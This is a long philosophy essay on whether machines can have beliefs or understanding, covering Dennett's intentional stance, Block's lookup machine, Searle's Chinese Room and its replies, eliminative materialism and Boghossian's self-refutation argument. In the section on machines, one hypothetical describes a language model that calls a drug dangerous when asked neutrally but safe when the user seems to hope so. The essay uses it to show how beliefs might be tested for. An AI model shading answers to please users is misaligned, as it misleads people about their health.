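In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine to show that behaving intelligently is not enough to be intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass an hour-long test of whether it talks like a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the people who wrote them.

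Nobody could build such a machine. If the judge could make any of a thousand sensible remarks at each turn, thirty turns would allow 10⁹⁰ possible sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett argues similarly that a brain, with its limited number of cells, can't store an answer for each of the endless situations it might face, so it must represent the world in some compact and general way. He concludes that his seemingly shallow test for belief puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer".

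But Block needed only a possible machine. Dennett says that being predictable in the right way is all there is to being a believer, and one imaginary exception would refute that claim. Dennett could reply that Block's machine would fall silent at the end of the hour, which nobody would predict of someone enjoying a conversation. Block could then make the stored conversations last longer than a human life. Dennett must then either call the machine a believer or add a rule about how believers have to work inside, and if he adds the rule, predictability is no longer all there is to belief. Block's objection therefore seems to refute the definition, but it gives much less reason to distrust prediction as evidence about machines that somebody could build.

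### Whether interpretation needs an interpreter

Dennett's view also seems to lead to an infinite regress. If Ann has beliefs only because Bob can interpret her, and Bob has them only because Carol can interpret him, the chain of interpreters never ends. If we stop at Bob and say that he has beliefs whether or not anyone can interpret him, we have given him the original intentionality that Dennett denies.

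Dennett answers that nobody has to interpret anything. We are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it would work is an objective fact. Foxes were predictable before there were people to predict them, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

This stops the regress, but the account is still somewhat circular. A prediction is about something, so we have explained what a fox's beliefs are in terms of something else that has content. The compression test helps a little, since the length of the shortest program that reproduces a record of chess moves doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But that program describes beliefs only when someone reads part of it as meaning that the rook is undefended. Dennett can therefore say that the pattern in the moves exists without an interpreter, but he has not explained, without using the notion of content, what makes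 it a pattern of beliefs about rooks.

### Egan's gloss and Neander's objection

Frances Egan gives interpretation a smaller role. Cognitive scientists explain abilities such as vision by describing what the brain computes, and in her view the theory itself consists of that description. When they add that some state represents an edge or a moving object, they are supplying what she calls a gloss, which helps them keep track of how the computation contributes to seeing. They choose the content that suits the ability they want to explain.

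An example from Neander shows why this is attractive. Certain cells in a toad's brain fire rapidly when something long moves lengthwise, as a worm does, and the toad then hunts it. A strip of cardboard also sets them off. If the firing means "food", the toad is wrong about the cardboard, but if it means "something moving like a worm", the toad is right. On a view like Egan's, someone studying toad vision can choose the second meaning because it helps explain vision, without supposing that there was already a fact about which meaning is correct.

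Neander argues that no stable position of this kind exists. The choice of content depends on what researchers are trying to explain, but trying to explain vision is itself a state with content. If we leave that content unexplained, we treat it as a basic feature of the world, much as a dualist does. Even setting this problem aside, if attributing content won't always be useful to science, we should expect to drop it eventually, which makes us eliminativists. If it will always be useful, it is hard to see why we shouldn't call content real and keep looking for its basis in nature.

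Egan replied that she was describing how cognitive scientists work and had no theory of what content really is. That is a fair defence, but it takes her out of the dispute, and Neander answered that she was no longer sure how much they disagreed. It also does not explain the beliefs of whole people, including the scientists.

Dennett can't defend himself this way, because his theory is about whole people. But he can accept that content is real if it is useful enough for long enough, since he thinks beliefs are "quite real enough to call real" as long as we can predict so well by talking about them. Neander's argument therefore moves him towards a realism he was already willing to accept. He would still deny that every state has exactly one correct content. When a commenter suggested that one state might really have different contents under different scientific methods, Neander conceded that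 her paper had no argument against this, though she doubted that science would turn out that way.

### What the view implies for machines

On Dennett's view, if we can predict a machine's behavior by attributing beliefs to it across a wide range of situations, including new ones, there is no further question about whether it really has those beliefs. We need to know whether it is conscious or what it is made of only if that would change our predictions. By this standard, a chess program has at most a few beliefs about chess, because it responds to moves in the game but not to other information, such as a warning that the building is on fire.

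With a language model there is much more to predict, and more that can go wrong. Suppose a model says a drug is dangerous when a user asks neutrally, but says it is safe when the user seems to hope so. One observer thinks the model believes the drug is dangerous and wants to please people. Another thinks it has no settled belief about the drug. They can test this by telling the model that only an honest answer will please them, or by having it plan a patient's treatment without hinting at what they hope to see. If the first observer predicts the results better, then on Dennett's view the model believes the drug is dangerous. If their predictions stay equally good however long they test it, there may be no fact about what it believes, as there may be none about Ella.

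## Searle's argument that running a program is not understanding, 1980 onward

John Searle disagreed with Dennett about machines. He argued that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding, so a machine could answer every question just as a person would and still not understand a word.

### The Chinese Room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) took as its example a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they will say no, even though that isn't in the story. Schank's program could do the same, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

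Some researchers said that programs like this literally understood stories and explained how people understand them. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view behind these claims, that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses programs to test theories about the mind.

Searle tests strong AI by imagining that he does the computer's work himself. He knows no Chinese and is locked alone in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". Nor does he know that they call the rules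 a "program" and the symbols he hands back "answers".

Suppose the rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, equally well. He knows that the English story is about a hamburger, but all he knows about the Chinese is which shapes go with which. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand any either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French better than German, but he puts the computer's understanding at zero.

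Before Searle, others had imagined people doing a computer's work. In 1948 Alan Turing described written instructions for playing chess that someone could follow without knowing the game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. In a 1961 Russian short story, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

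### The argument in premises

Searle later set out his reasoning as a short proof. A version appears in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 book, and Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gives it roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal: they specify what to do with symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form alone is not enough for content.

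Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The Chinese Room supports the third premise, which Searle also regarded as a logical truth. He imagined the man in the room reading the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Searle argued that the rules for shuffling the symbols fit any of these readings, so the rules can't give the symbols a meaning.

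This is close to Kripke's point about the adding machine, but the Chinese and chess readings are not equally good. To read a long Chinese conversation as a legal game of chess, you would probably need a key about as long as the conversation, and the key wouldn't help you read the next remark. By Dennett's test, the chess reading doesn't pick out a real pattern. So there is more reason to prefer the Chinese reading than an observer's whim, though the symbols may still mean nothing to the man or the machine.

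The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), objected that the third premise assumes what Searle needs to prove. Researchers in AI had proposed that the right manipulation of symbols, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce real thought, and Searle simply denied it. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell had suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the Churchlands compared Searle to an imaginary critic of Maxwell who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that electromagnetism is not enough for light. Maxwell was right, and the critic sees no light because he waves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly. The Churchlands agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought that only research could show whether a program might.

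Searle replied that physicists could explain light by what electromagnetic waves cause, whereas 0s and 1s have no physical powers to discover. That is true of a program in the abstract, but a computer running one is a physical object with causal powers. David Chalmers made this point by parodying Searle's argument: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough for making a cake.

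Searle could answer that the same program runs on silicon chips or on beer cans powered by windmills, and that these machines share only a formal pattern. His critics say they also share a causal organisation. In each machine, one state causes the next, and would have caused a different one if the input had been different. The third premise is plausible if it is about symbols considered apart from any machine. But Searle needs the stronger claim that a causal organisation can't be enough for content, which is much less obvious.

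### Whether memorising the rules answers the systems reply

Many critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that he is only one part of a larger system, as a central processor is only one part of a computer. They argue that the whole system, including the rule book and the stacks of paper, does understand. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Nothing in the system is now outside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

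That conclusion doesn't follow, because a part of someone may do things that the person can't. In Jack Copeland's example, when a fielder catches a cricket ball, parts of the brain may solve equations that the fielder couldn't. Ned Block and David Cole argue that memorising the rules would produce something like two people in one head. If you asked Searle in Chinese how tall he was or what he had eaten for breakfast, the answers would come from the program and needn't be true of him. Anyone who understood the Chinese would be someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand it isn't evidence that nobody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this version the virtual mind reply.

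Searle had considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He said they were not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers and the Chinese one knows only which shape follows which. In his view, the only reason to think the Chinese subsystem understands is that its answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He added that by this standard his stomach might understand things too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing. The stomach is a poor comparison because nobody can converse with one, but he is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to believe the system understands.

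Having the man memorise the rules therefore doesn't defeat the systems reply, but the reply doesn't prove that anything in the room understands Chinese. This is a bigger problem for Searle than for his critics, because he offered the room as a counterexample to strong AI. He needs to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and he has shown only that the man doesn't.

### Robots, simulated brains and other minds

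Another reply is that the computer lacks understanding because it has no contact with the world. If engineers put it in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols could come to stand for the things it saw and handled. Searle says this reply already gives up strong AI, since it adds something to the program. He also thinks the addition is useless. If he sat inside the robot's head, some of the symbols he received would come from the camera and some of those he handed back would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this. In *Can Computers Think?*, the robot picks up a hamburger, which sends the hamburger symbol into the room, and he still can't know what the symbol means.

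Searle's first point succeeds, because if a machine needs a camera to understand, its program isn't enough. His second point fails for the same reason as his answer to the systems reply. People who think that symbols get their content from causal links with things don't require anyone inside the machine to know about the links. Jerry Fodor, who agreed in 1980 that a program alone was not enough, argued that a man in the robot's head might be the wrong sort of link. He admitted that nobody knew what the right sort was. Philosophers now ask what links language models have to the things they write about, since the models learn largely from text.

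Another suggestion is that the program simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain as she answers the questions. Searle replaces the computer with a man turning taps on a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argues that a simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

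The man's ignorance no longer matters here, because nobody expects him to understand Chinese by turning taps. The example now rests on the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything, and someone might say the same about brain cells if they didn't know what brains can do. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that respond in the same way. If Searle is right, she will keep talking exactly as before but will eventually stop meaning anything by it, and it is hard to say when. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but an artificial heart really does pump blood, because pumping depends on what a device does and not on what it is made of. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like pumping or like being wet, and neither the storm nor the water pipes can settle that.

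Searle extended his argument to neural networks, the kind of system that language models are, by imagining a gym full of English speakers who each do the work of one cell in the network. He pointed out that one man could also do all their calculations in turn. If the man didn't understand Chinese solely by doing the calculations, Searle argued, the network wouldn't either. Copeland replies that Searle is confusing a simulation with the thing simulated, a mistake Searle himself warned against. A man could simulate a network without sharing its understanding, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet. Searle avoids part of this objection by saying "solely", but his conclusion then allows a network to understand because of some physical feature that the man's calculations don't reproduce.

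The other minds reply is that we know other people understand only by how they behave, so if a computer behaves the same way, we should say that it understands too. Searle answers that he is not asking how we know that people understand, but what we are attributing to them when we say they do. This answers the reply, because two things can pass the same test and still differ. But he also has to explain why the same behaviour should count as evidence in one case but not the other. He says we would naturally credit a humanlike robot with a mind until we learned that it was running a program. But he also holds that brains run any number of programs and still understand, so learning that the robot runs a program is not enough reason to deny it a mind.

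The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty about evolution. If creatures without understanding could behave exactly as we do, natural selection could not have favoured understanding. Searle can reasonably answer that selection could act only on the brains our ancestors actually had. If the brains that produced clever behaviour did so by understanding, they would have spread, even if water pipes could in principle have produced the same behaviour.

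### Causal powers

Searle thought that the brain produces intentionality as other organs produce milk or bile. He gave the example of thirst, whose physical cause we partly know. A chemical called angiotensin II makes certain cells in the hypothalamus fire, and the person feels thirsty. Searle therefore added a fourth premise, that brains cause minds, and inferred that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's. Similarly, a diesel engine that drives a car as fast as a petrol engine must deliver at least as much power, though it may work differently.

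This leaves open what such a thing could be made of. In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle imagined opening the heads of Martians who clearly have minds and finding only green slime, which would then have the necessary powers. He also said that, for all we know, silicon chips might have them, and he thought an exact copy of a human body could think. When asked whether a machine could think, he answered that it obviously could, because we are machines and we think.

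His conclusion is therefore about programs, not machines. It doesn't rule out that some present-day computers understand. Searle considered whether computers might give off consciousness the way they give off heat and noise. He thought the idea was scientifically out of the question, but said the Chinese Room was not meant to refute it. If his argument is sound, it shows that a language model's program alone can't make it understand. To show that the machine running the program doesn't understand, he would also have to say which of the brain's powers matter and show that the machine lacks them.

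Searle couldn't do that because, as he said, science knew very little about how brains produce mental states. Margaret Boden and Steven Pinker suggested that the brain's important features are the connections between its cells and the information they carry, which a machine might be able to match. Dennett went further and said that programming "is precisely what could give something a mind", because it changes which states of a machine lead to which others. But he thought that, in practice, probably only a brain could run the right programs.

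### Whether anything computes without an observer

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he argued that they do so only relative to someone who interprets them. A computer contains voltages, and people decide which count as 0 and which as 1. Searle contrasted computers with carburettors. Pylyshyn had said that trained pigeons could carry out a computation, but nobody suggests making a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. Searle claimed that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the steps of the program.

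If everything computes, saying that the brain computes doesn't explain thinking. A review of one of Searle's books in The New York Review of Books also describes a circularity. If something runs a program only because a mind can interpret it that way, we can't explain what a mind is by saying that the brain runs a program.

Chalmers, Block and John Haugeland reply that the wall isn't running WordStar. When a computer runs a word processor, pressing K puts a K on the screen, and pressing J would have put a J there. The molecules in a wall might match one run of the program, but nothing makes them respond correctly to a different key. Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but still insisted that symbols exist only for an observer, since they aren't a category in physics. Georges Rey answers that this doesn't follow, because predators aren't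 a category in physics either, yet a hawk is a predator whatever anyone thinks.

Some of what a computer does depends on how we label it. Suppose an electronic gate gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If we count high as 1, the gate computes "and", but if we count high as 0, the same gate computes "or". The labels don't affect how the gate responds to voltages, though. Someone who thinks the mind is computational can say that this causal behaviour is what matters, and Searle's argument doesn't count against that claim.

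Searle's newer argument also weakens the Chinese Room's suggestion that a running computer has only form. If symbols exist only for observers, the computer itself is a physical system with causal powers, as a brain is, and the question is whether those powers are enough for content.

### The premise that minds have contents

Searle did little to defend his second premise, that human minds have contents. In *Can Computers Think?* he calls it "just an obvious fact about how our minds work". In 1980 he compared it to the assumption in physics that there are physical objects. He also said that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory is false if it denies this. One of the objections he listed in 1990 is that meaning is a prescientific illusion and brains, like computers, contain only syntax. Searle didn't answer it separately. He said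 that all the objections failed to address the distinction between formal symbols and mental contents, but this one addresses it directly by denying that mental contents exist.

Some critics pointed out that the symbols in the room have meaning, since they are Chinese sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replied that this meaning depends on the Chinese speakers outside, and that he was talking about intrinsic intentionality, his term for original intentionality. The second premise must therefore be that minds have intrinsic intentionality. Dennett denies that they do, so the argument gives him no reason to treat machines differently from people.

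Quine and Kripke also raise a problem for the premise, because they ask what fixes the meaning of people's words, as Searle asks of the symbols in the room. If no fact settles whether the man means plus or quus by "plus", his English is as open to rival interpretations as the Chinese. Searle would reply, as he did to Quine, that he knows what he means.

Attitude eliminativists can accept the second premise, that minds have contents, if they think that brains still represent the world, but content eliminativists have to reject it. The other two premises would still imply that running a program doesn't give a machine any content, but people wouldn't have any either, so this would no longer be a difference between them. It also wouldn't follow that a program isn't enough for a mind, because if minds don't have contents, a machine could lack them and still have a mind.

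If content eliminativists are right that thoughts and words have no meaning, the man in Searle's room would still use English and Chinese differently. If someone asks him in English to close the window, he closes it, but if they ask in Chinese, he looks up which symbols to hand back. An eliminativist can describe this as a difference in how the two languages connect with his eyes, hands and memory, without saying that he knows what the English means. But engineers could give a robot connections like these. Searle's complaint that nobody inside the robot knows what its symbols mean would then be no objection, because on this view people don't know what their own words mean either.

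## Eliminative materialism and the charge that it refutes itself, 1981–2002

In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that beliefs and desires belong to a theory about why people act as they do, and that the theory is probably false. If it is false in the way he suspected, nobody has ever believed or wanted anything. Philosophers call this position eliminative materialism. Many critics have replied that it refutes itself, because nobody can sincerely assert it without believing it.

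### Churchland's case against folk psychology

When we explain what people do, we rely on rules that we rarely state. If Alice wants coffee and believes that the best way to get some is to walk to the corner, she will probably walk there unless something stops her. Wilfrid Sellars had suggested in 1956 that we inherit a theory of the mind from our culture and don't simply observe our own minds. He thought this theory, folk psychology, was correct. Churchland agreed that it was a theory and judged it as he would any other.

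Churchland thought folk psychology did badly as a theory. It explains almost nothing about why we sleep and dream, how we learn and remember, or what goes wrong in mental illness. It has also stagnated, since we explain one another's behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. It fits poorly with neuroscience, because neuroscientists describe cells firing at different rates and have found nothing that looks like a belief about coffee. Earlier folk theories of motion, living things and disease were all badly wrong. Churchland thought our ancestors were unlikely to have got the mind right, since it is much harder to understand.

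Defenders of folk psychology reply that a theory can leave much unexplained without being false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* recounts. They add that folk psychology predicts behaviour very well and has inspired productive research in scientific psychology. Churchland answered that people also thought phlogiston theory was successful, because they ignored its failures until they had something better. He gave a similar answer to those who say they can observe their own beliefs. People once "saw" demons, and what we seem to find when we look inward may depend on the theory we have learned.

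The poor record of other folk theories is weaker evidence against folk psychology than it seems. Folk medicine failed at its main task, curing people. Folk psychology's main task is predicting what people will do, and it does this well enough for two strangers to arrange by telephone to meet in another city. This success matters more than its failure to explain dreams.

Beliefs could exist even if folk psychology is false. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but the planets he described exist. By contrast, when scientists stopped explaining heat by a fluid called caloric, they concluded that there was no such fluid. Churchland therefore has to show that beliefs are more like caloric than like planets, and that the science that replaces folk psychology will contain nothing similar enough to a belief to be called one.

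Paul Churchland was an attitude eliminativist with his own account of how brains represent the world, called "state space" semantics. Devitt and Rey (1991), in *Transcending Transcendentalism*, mention it as one of the few attempts to replace the usual account of meaning. It treats the activity of a neural network as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. If the network responds to similar faces with similar patterns of activity, their points lie close together, and the layout of the points works somewhat like a map of faces. A map can be more or less accurate without being made of sentences that are true or false. On this view, people and machines could both represent faces even if neither had beliefs about them.

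### A network without separate beliefs

Critics had complained that they couldn't imagine a psychology without beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, tried to supply an example. They argued only that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to say whether memory does work that way, and they pointed out that anyone certain that beliefs exist could use the same argument to conclude that it doesn't.

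The argument depends on Ramsey and his colleagues' claim that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity. This is the view that beliefs are separate states, that each has a content, and that each can help to cause behaviour and other beliefs. If beliefs are separate, we can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

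A person can also reason about something without using every relevant belief they hold. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

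Many older psychological models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, for example, each remembered proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. You can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest of the network. You can also check whether the model used a particular node to answer a question.

Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, that judged whether sentences about animals were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They coded each sentence as sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. The network learned sixteen sentences:

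| Animal | Has (true) | Has (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | fur, paws, fleas, legs | scales, fins |
| Cats | fur, paws, fleas | gills, fins |
| Fish | scales, fins, gills | legs, fleas |

Backpropagation, a standard learning procedure, adjusted the strengths of the connections between units and each unit's bias, a number that makes the unit easier or harder to activate. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also handled some sentences that were not in its training data, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

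If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, everything Network A has learned is stored in 68 connection strengths and five biases. No single number stores the fact that dogs have fur. The network uses many of its connections to judge any one sentence, and it reuses each of them for many others. Ramsey and his colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used one stored fact and not another, as we can ask about Clouseau and the hotel.

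They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra fact would be an extra node. But the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the fact about eggs. A network trained on a few more or fewer sentences would be different again. All these networks store the fact that dogs have fur, but their connections and biases have nothing in common that could figure in a scientific law. In folk psychology, by contrast, the people who believe that dogs have fur count as a real psychological group.

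Widespread differences between the two networks don't show that the fact about eggs is spread throughout the network. Neural networks usually start with random connection strengths, and two with different starting points tend to end up different even if they learn exactly the same sentences. The argument from Network A alone doesn't have this weakness.

Ramsey and his colleagues considered whether the network might contain separate beliefs that are just hard to find. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew where they were could delete that sentence and no other. They admitted that they couldn't rule out a hidden code like this, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel later described a very simple network that stores information in a distributed way, but in which a single representation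 can be added or deleted. Researchers have since looked for beliefs inside language models, which are vastly larger.

Another suggestion was that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity that the sentence produces in the hidden units (21, 75, 73 and 12 in Network A). But the pattern disappears as soon as the network receives another sentence, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about them. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but Ramsey and his colleagues replied that the same connections underlie all the network's dispositions, so one can't be at work while another is idle.

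### Egan's reply and Stich's change of mind

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, with a small correction. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he must also forget that he unplugged something, so we can't lose beliefs strictly one at a time. But she denies that the network threatens beliefs, because a proposition stored across many connections, rather than in a separate part of the network, can still have effects.

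Egan also argues that one science can treat something as a single cause even if a more basic science has no reason to pick it out. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a unit, though she thought biochemists would probably find nothing special about its structure. The example is unfortunate, since biochemists had traced the disease to a single changed amino acid by the 1950s. But the general point is sound, since tables can hold up lamps even though quantum physics has no laws about tables.

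Egan then asks what people who talk about beliefs are committed to. By the age of six or seven, children are good at explaining what others do by what they believe and want, but they have no idea how brains store information. There is also no evidence that adults share a view on the matter. She concludes that people who use folk psychology take beliefs to be internal states that have contents and cause behaviour, and leave it to scientists to find out how those states work.

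On this account, unlike Dennett's, something can behave like a believer without being one. Egan imagines a robot that behaves just like a person because Martians control all its movements from a distance. We could predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent, but the beliefs that cause that behavior belong to the Martians. For a similar reason, a court would not convict someone of murder if he killed while under a hypnotist's control.

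Egan's reply shows that the conclusion about beliefs doesn't follow from the way the network stores information. It is less clear what she should say about Clouseau. She grants that one of his beliefs can be active while another is idle, so something in the network would have to account for the difference, even though most of its connections take part in every judgement. We could try to erase the fact about the hotel and see whether the network still produces the judgement that the butler is lying. If it does, the fact wasn't necessary, but the network may still have used it. If Egan is right about folk psychology, though, we can't dismiss the idea that a machine has beliefs just because nobody can point to where they are stored.

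Stephen Stich, one of the three philosophers behind the network argument, later gave up eliminativism. In a 1983 book subtitled *The Case Against Belief*, he had argued that scientific psychology should not classify mental states by what they are about, partly because such classifications are vague and break down for very young children. If a small child says that her grandmother is dead but expects her for lunch, it is hard to say what the child believes. But as Stich recognised, things can exist even if science has no use for the category they belong to, as weeds do even though botany has no such category.

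In the 1990s Stich came to doubt that the stronger claim, that there are no beliefs, has a clear meaning. It implies that the word "belief" refers to nothing, and whether that is so depends on how wrong a theory has to be before its words refer to nothing. William Lycan was willing to give up much of what common sense says about beliefs and still hold that the word refers to some inner state that carries information. In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues had objected that by this standard phlogiston exists too, and is really oxygen. But they had no general rule to offer and said the decision was bound to be "a judgment call". Stich came to think that no principled rule exists. If so, it may never be clear whether science has shown that there are no beliefs, or only that beliefs are not what we took them to be.

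This conclusion is as awkward for people who think beliefs exist as for people who deny it, because it also leaves unclear what it would take for "belief" to refer to something. Even without a rule, almost everyone agrees that "demon" refers to nothing, and a future neuroscience might make beliefs look equally unreal. Stich's argument therefore gives reason to doubt that the dispute will have a definite answer, but little reason to think that beliefs are safe from elimination.

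Content eliminativists have a more basic problem. If nothing is about anything, the words "neuron" and "table" fail to refer, just as "belief" does. So they can't cite failure to refer as a reason to prefer neuroscience to folk psychology.

### Whether an eliminativist must believe her own view

In the simplest version of the charge, an eliminativist sincerely says, "There are no beliefs." If she is sincere, she believes what she says, so she has at least one belief and her claim is false. Lynne Rudder Baker called denying that we have beliefs "cognitive suicide".

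Devitt (1990) explains in *Transcendentalism About Content* that the self-refutation argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The idea that sincere speakers believe what they say is part of folk psychology, which the eliminativist rejects. She thinks that something else happens when people speak sincerely, and that a better theory will describe it. Churchland had made the same point in 1981 with a parody. Someone denies that living things contain a vital spirit. A critic objects that if she were right, she would have no vital spirit and so would be dead, and the noises from her mouth would mean nothing.

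The parody is fair, but biologists can now explain what keeps the speaker alive without mentioning a vital spirit, whereas eliminativists can't yet explain sincere assertion without mentioning beliefs. Devitt regards this as a serious problem and thinks no eliminativist has come close to providing such an explanation. But he argues that lacking one makes eliminativism implausible, not incoherent.

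In *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, Parent (2024) proposes part of a reply, an account that distinguishes affirming from lying without mentioning what the speaker believes. On this account, to affirm a sentence is to be disposed to utter it in what Ruth Millikan calls "Normal" conditions, which needn't be the usual ones. Very few sperm ever fertilise an egg, but animals go on producing sperm because some do. Similarly, people might utter some sentence mostly to deceive, but it stays in use because of the occasions on which hearers can rely on it, and those occasions are the Normal ones.

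### Boghossian's argument

In 1990 Paul Boghossian published a more difficult argument, aimed at people who deny that thoughts have content. He argued that the best-known arguments against content, such as Quine's, apply to sentences as much as to thoughts, so they cannot be used against thoughts alone. Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism*, added that words have their meanings by convention, and conventions depend on what people believe and intend. Someone who denies that thoughts have content must therefore also deny that any sentence has a truth condition, including the sentences in which she states her view.

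The argument relies on a distinction between two views of truth. On the deflationary view, calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it. The word "true" remains useful because someone who has forgotten what Goldbach's conjecture is can still endorse it by calling it true. On the robust view, truth is a real property of some sentences, and it helps explain how language works.

Boghossian considers two ways to state the denial, both familiar from ethics. Some philosophers who think that nothing is right or wrong say that all moral judgements are false. Others agree with A. J. Ayer that moral language doesn't state facts. According to Ayer, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, while also expressing disapproval.

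Suppose the denier says that every claim of the form "this sentence has such-and-such a truth condition" is false. A claim is false, it seems, when it has a truth condition that the world doesn't meet. So if these claims are all false, they themselves have truth conditions, which contradicts the denier's position.

Suppose instead that she takes Ayer's approach, and says that claims about truth conditions don't state facts. Boghossian argues that this leads to two incompatible conclusions about the word "true":

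- Whether a sentence is true depends partly on its truth condition. If no facts settle what its truth condition is, no facts settle whether it is true, so "true" does not name a real property.
- On the deflationary view, every meaningful statement can be true or false. The denier says that some meaningful statements, namely those about truth conditions, can't be either. She must therefore have robust truth in mind, so "true" does name a real property.

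### Replies from Devitt and Wright

Devitt answers the charge about falsehood by separating robust truth from deflationary truth. Someone who denies that any sentence has robust truth conditions can still say it is false that some sentences do, as long as she uses "false" in the deflationary sense. She is then only repeating her denial, so she doesn't contradict herself. Devitt and Rey report that Boghossian later accepted this criticism as "strictly correct".

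The denier could even stop using "true" and "false". Devitt thinks the denier needs a new theory of language anyway, and that theory will have to give her some way of criticising sentences. If the theory explains a sentence's meaning by what would confirm it, for example, she can say that claims about truth conditions are disconfirmed.

Devitt changed his treatment of the other contradiction. In 1990 he argued that no denier would accept the definitions from which Boghossian derived it. Ayer, for instance, explained factual statements by how we verify them, not by their truth conditions. But in passing Devitt allowed that the definitions did lead to a contradiction. A year later he and Georges Rey called this concession careless. They could have pointed out that saying a river is not divine doesn't imply that being divine is a real property. Likewise, saying that a sentence is neither robustly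 true nor robustly false doesn't imply that robust truth is a real property.

Wright is more sympathetic to Boghossian. He accepts that the denier is committed to both conclusions about "true", but argues that "names a real property" means something different in each. He suggests using "true" for statements that describe reality and "correct" for statements we can properly assert, whether or not they describe reality, so that a moral judgement might be correct without being true.

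The denier can then say that "true" names no real property, meaning that when we call a statement true, our claim is at best correct. She can also say that "true" does name a real property, meaning only that some correct statements are not true. These claims conflict only if the division between true and merely correct statements must itself be a matter of truth, not just of correctness. The denier has good reason to reject that assumption, because the division depends on the statements' content, and she thinks no facts settle a statement's content.

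Boghossian tried to block this by insisting there is only one concept of truth. Wright replied that anyone who says some area of language doesn't state facts, even if it is only ethics, already needs a lesser kind of truth for that area. That seems right, so Boghossian's premise would cause trouble for many philosophers who have never doubted that sentences have content.

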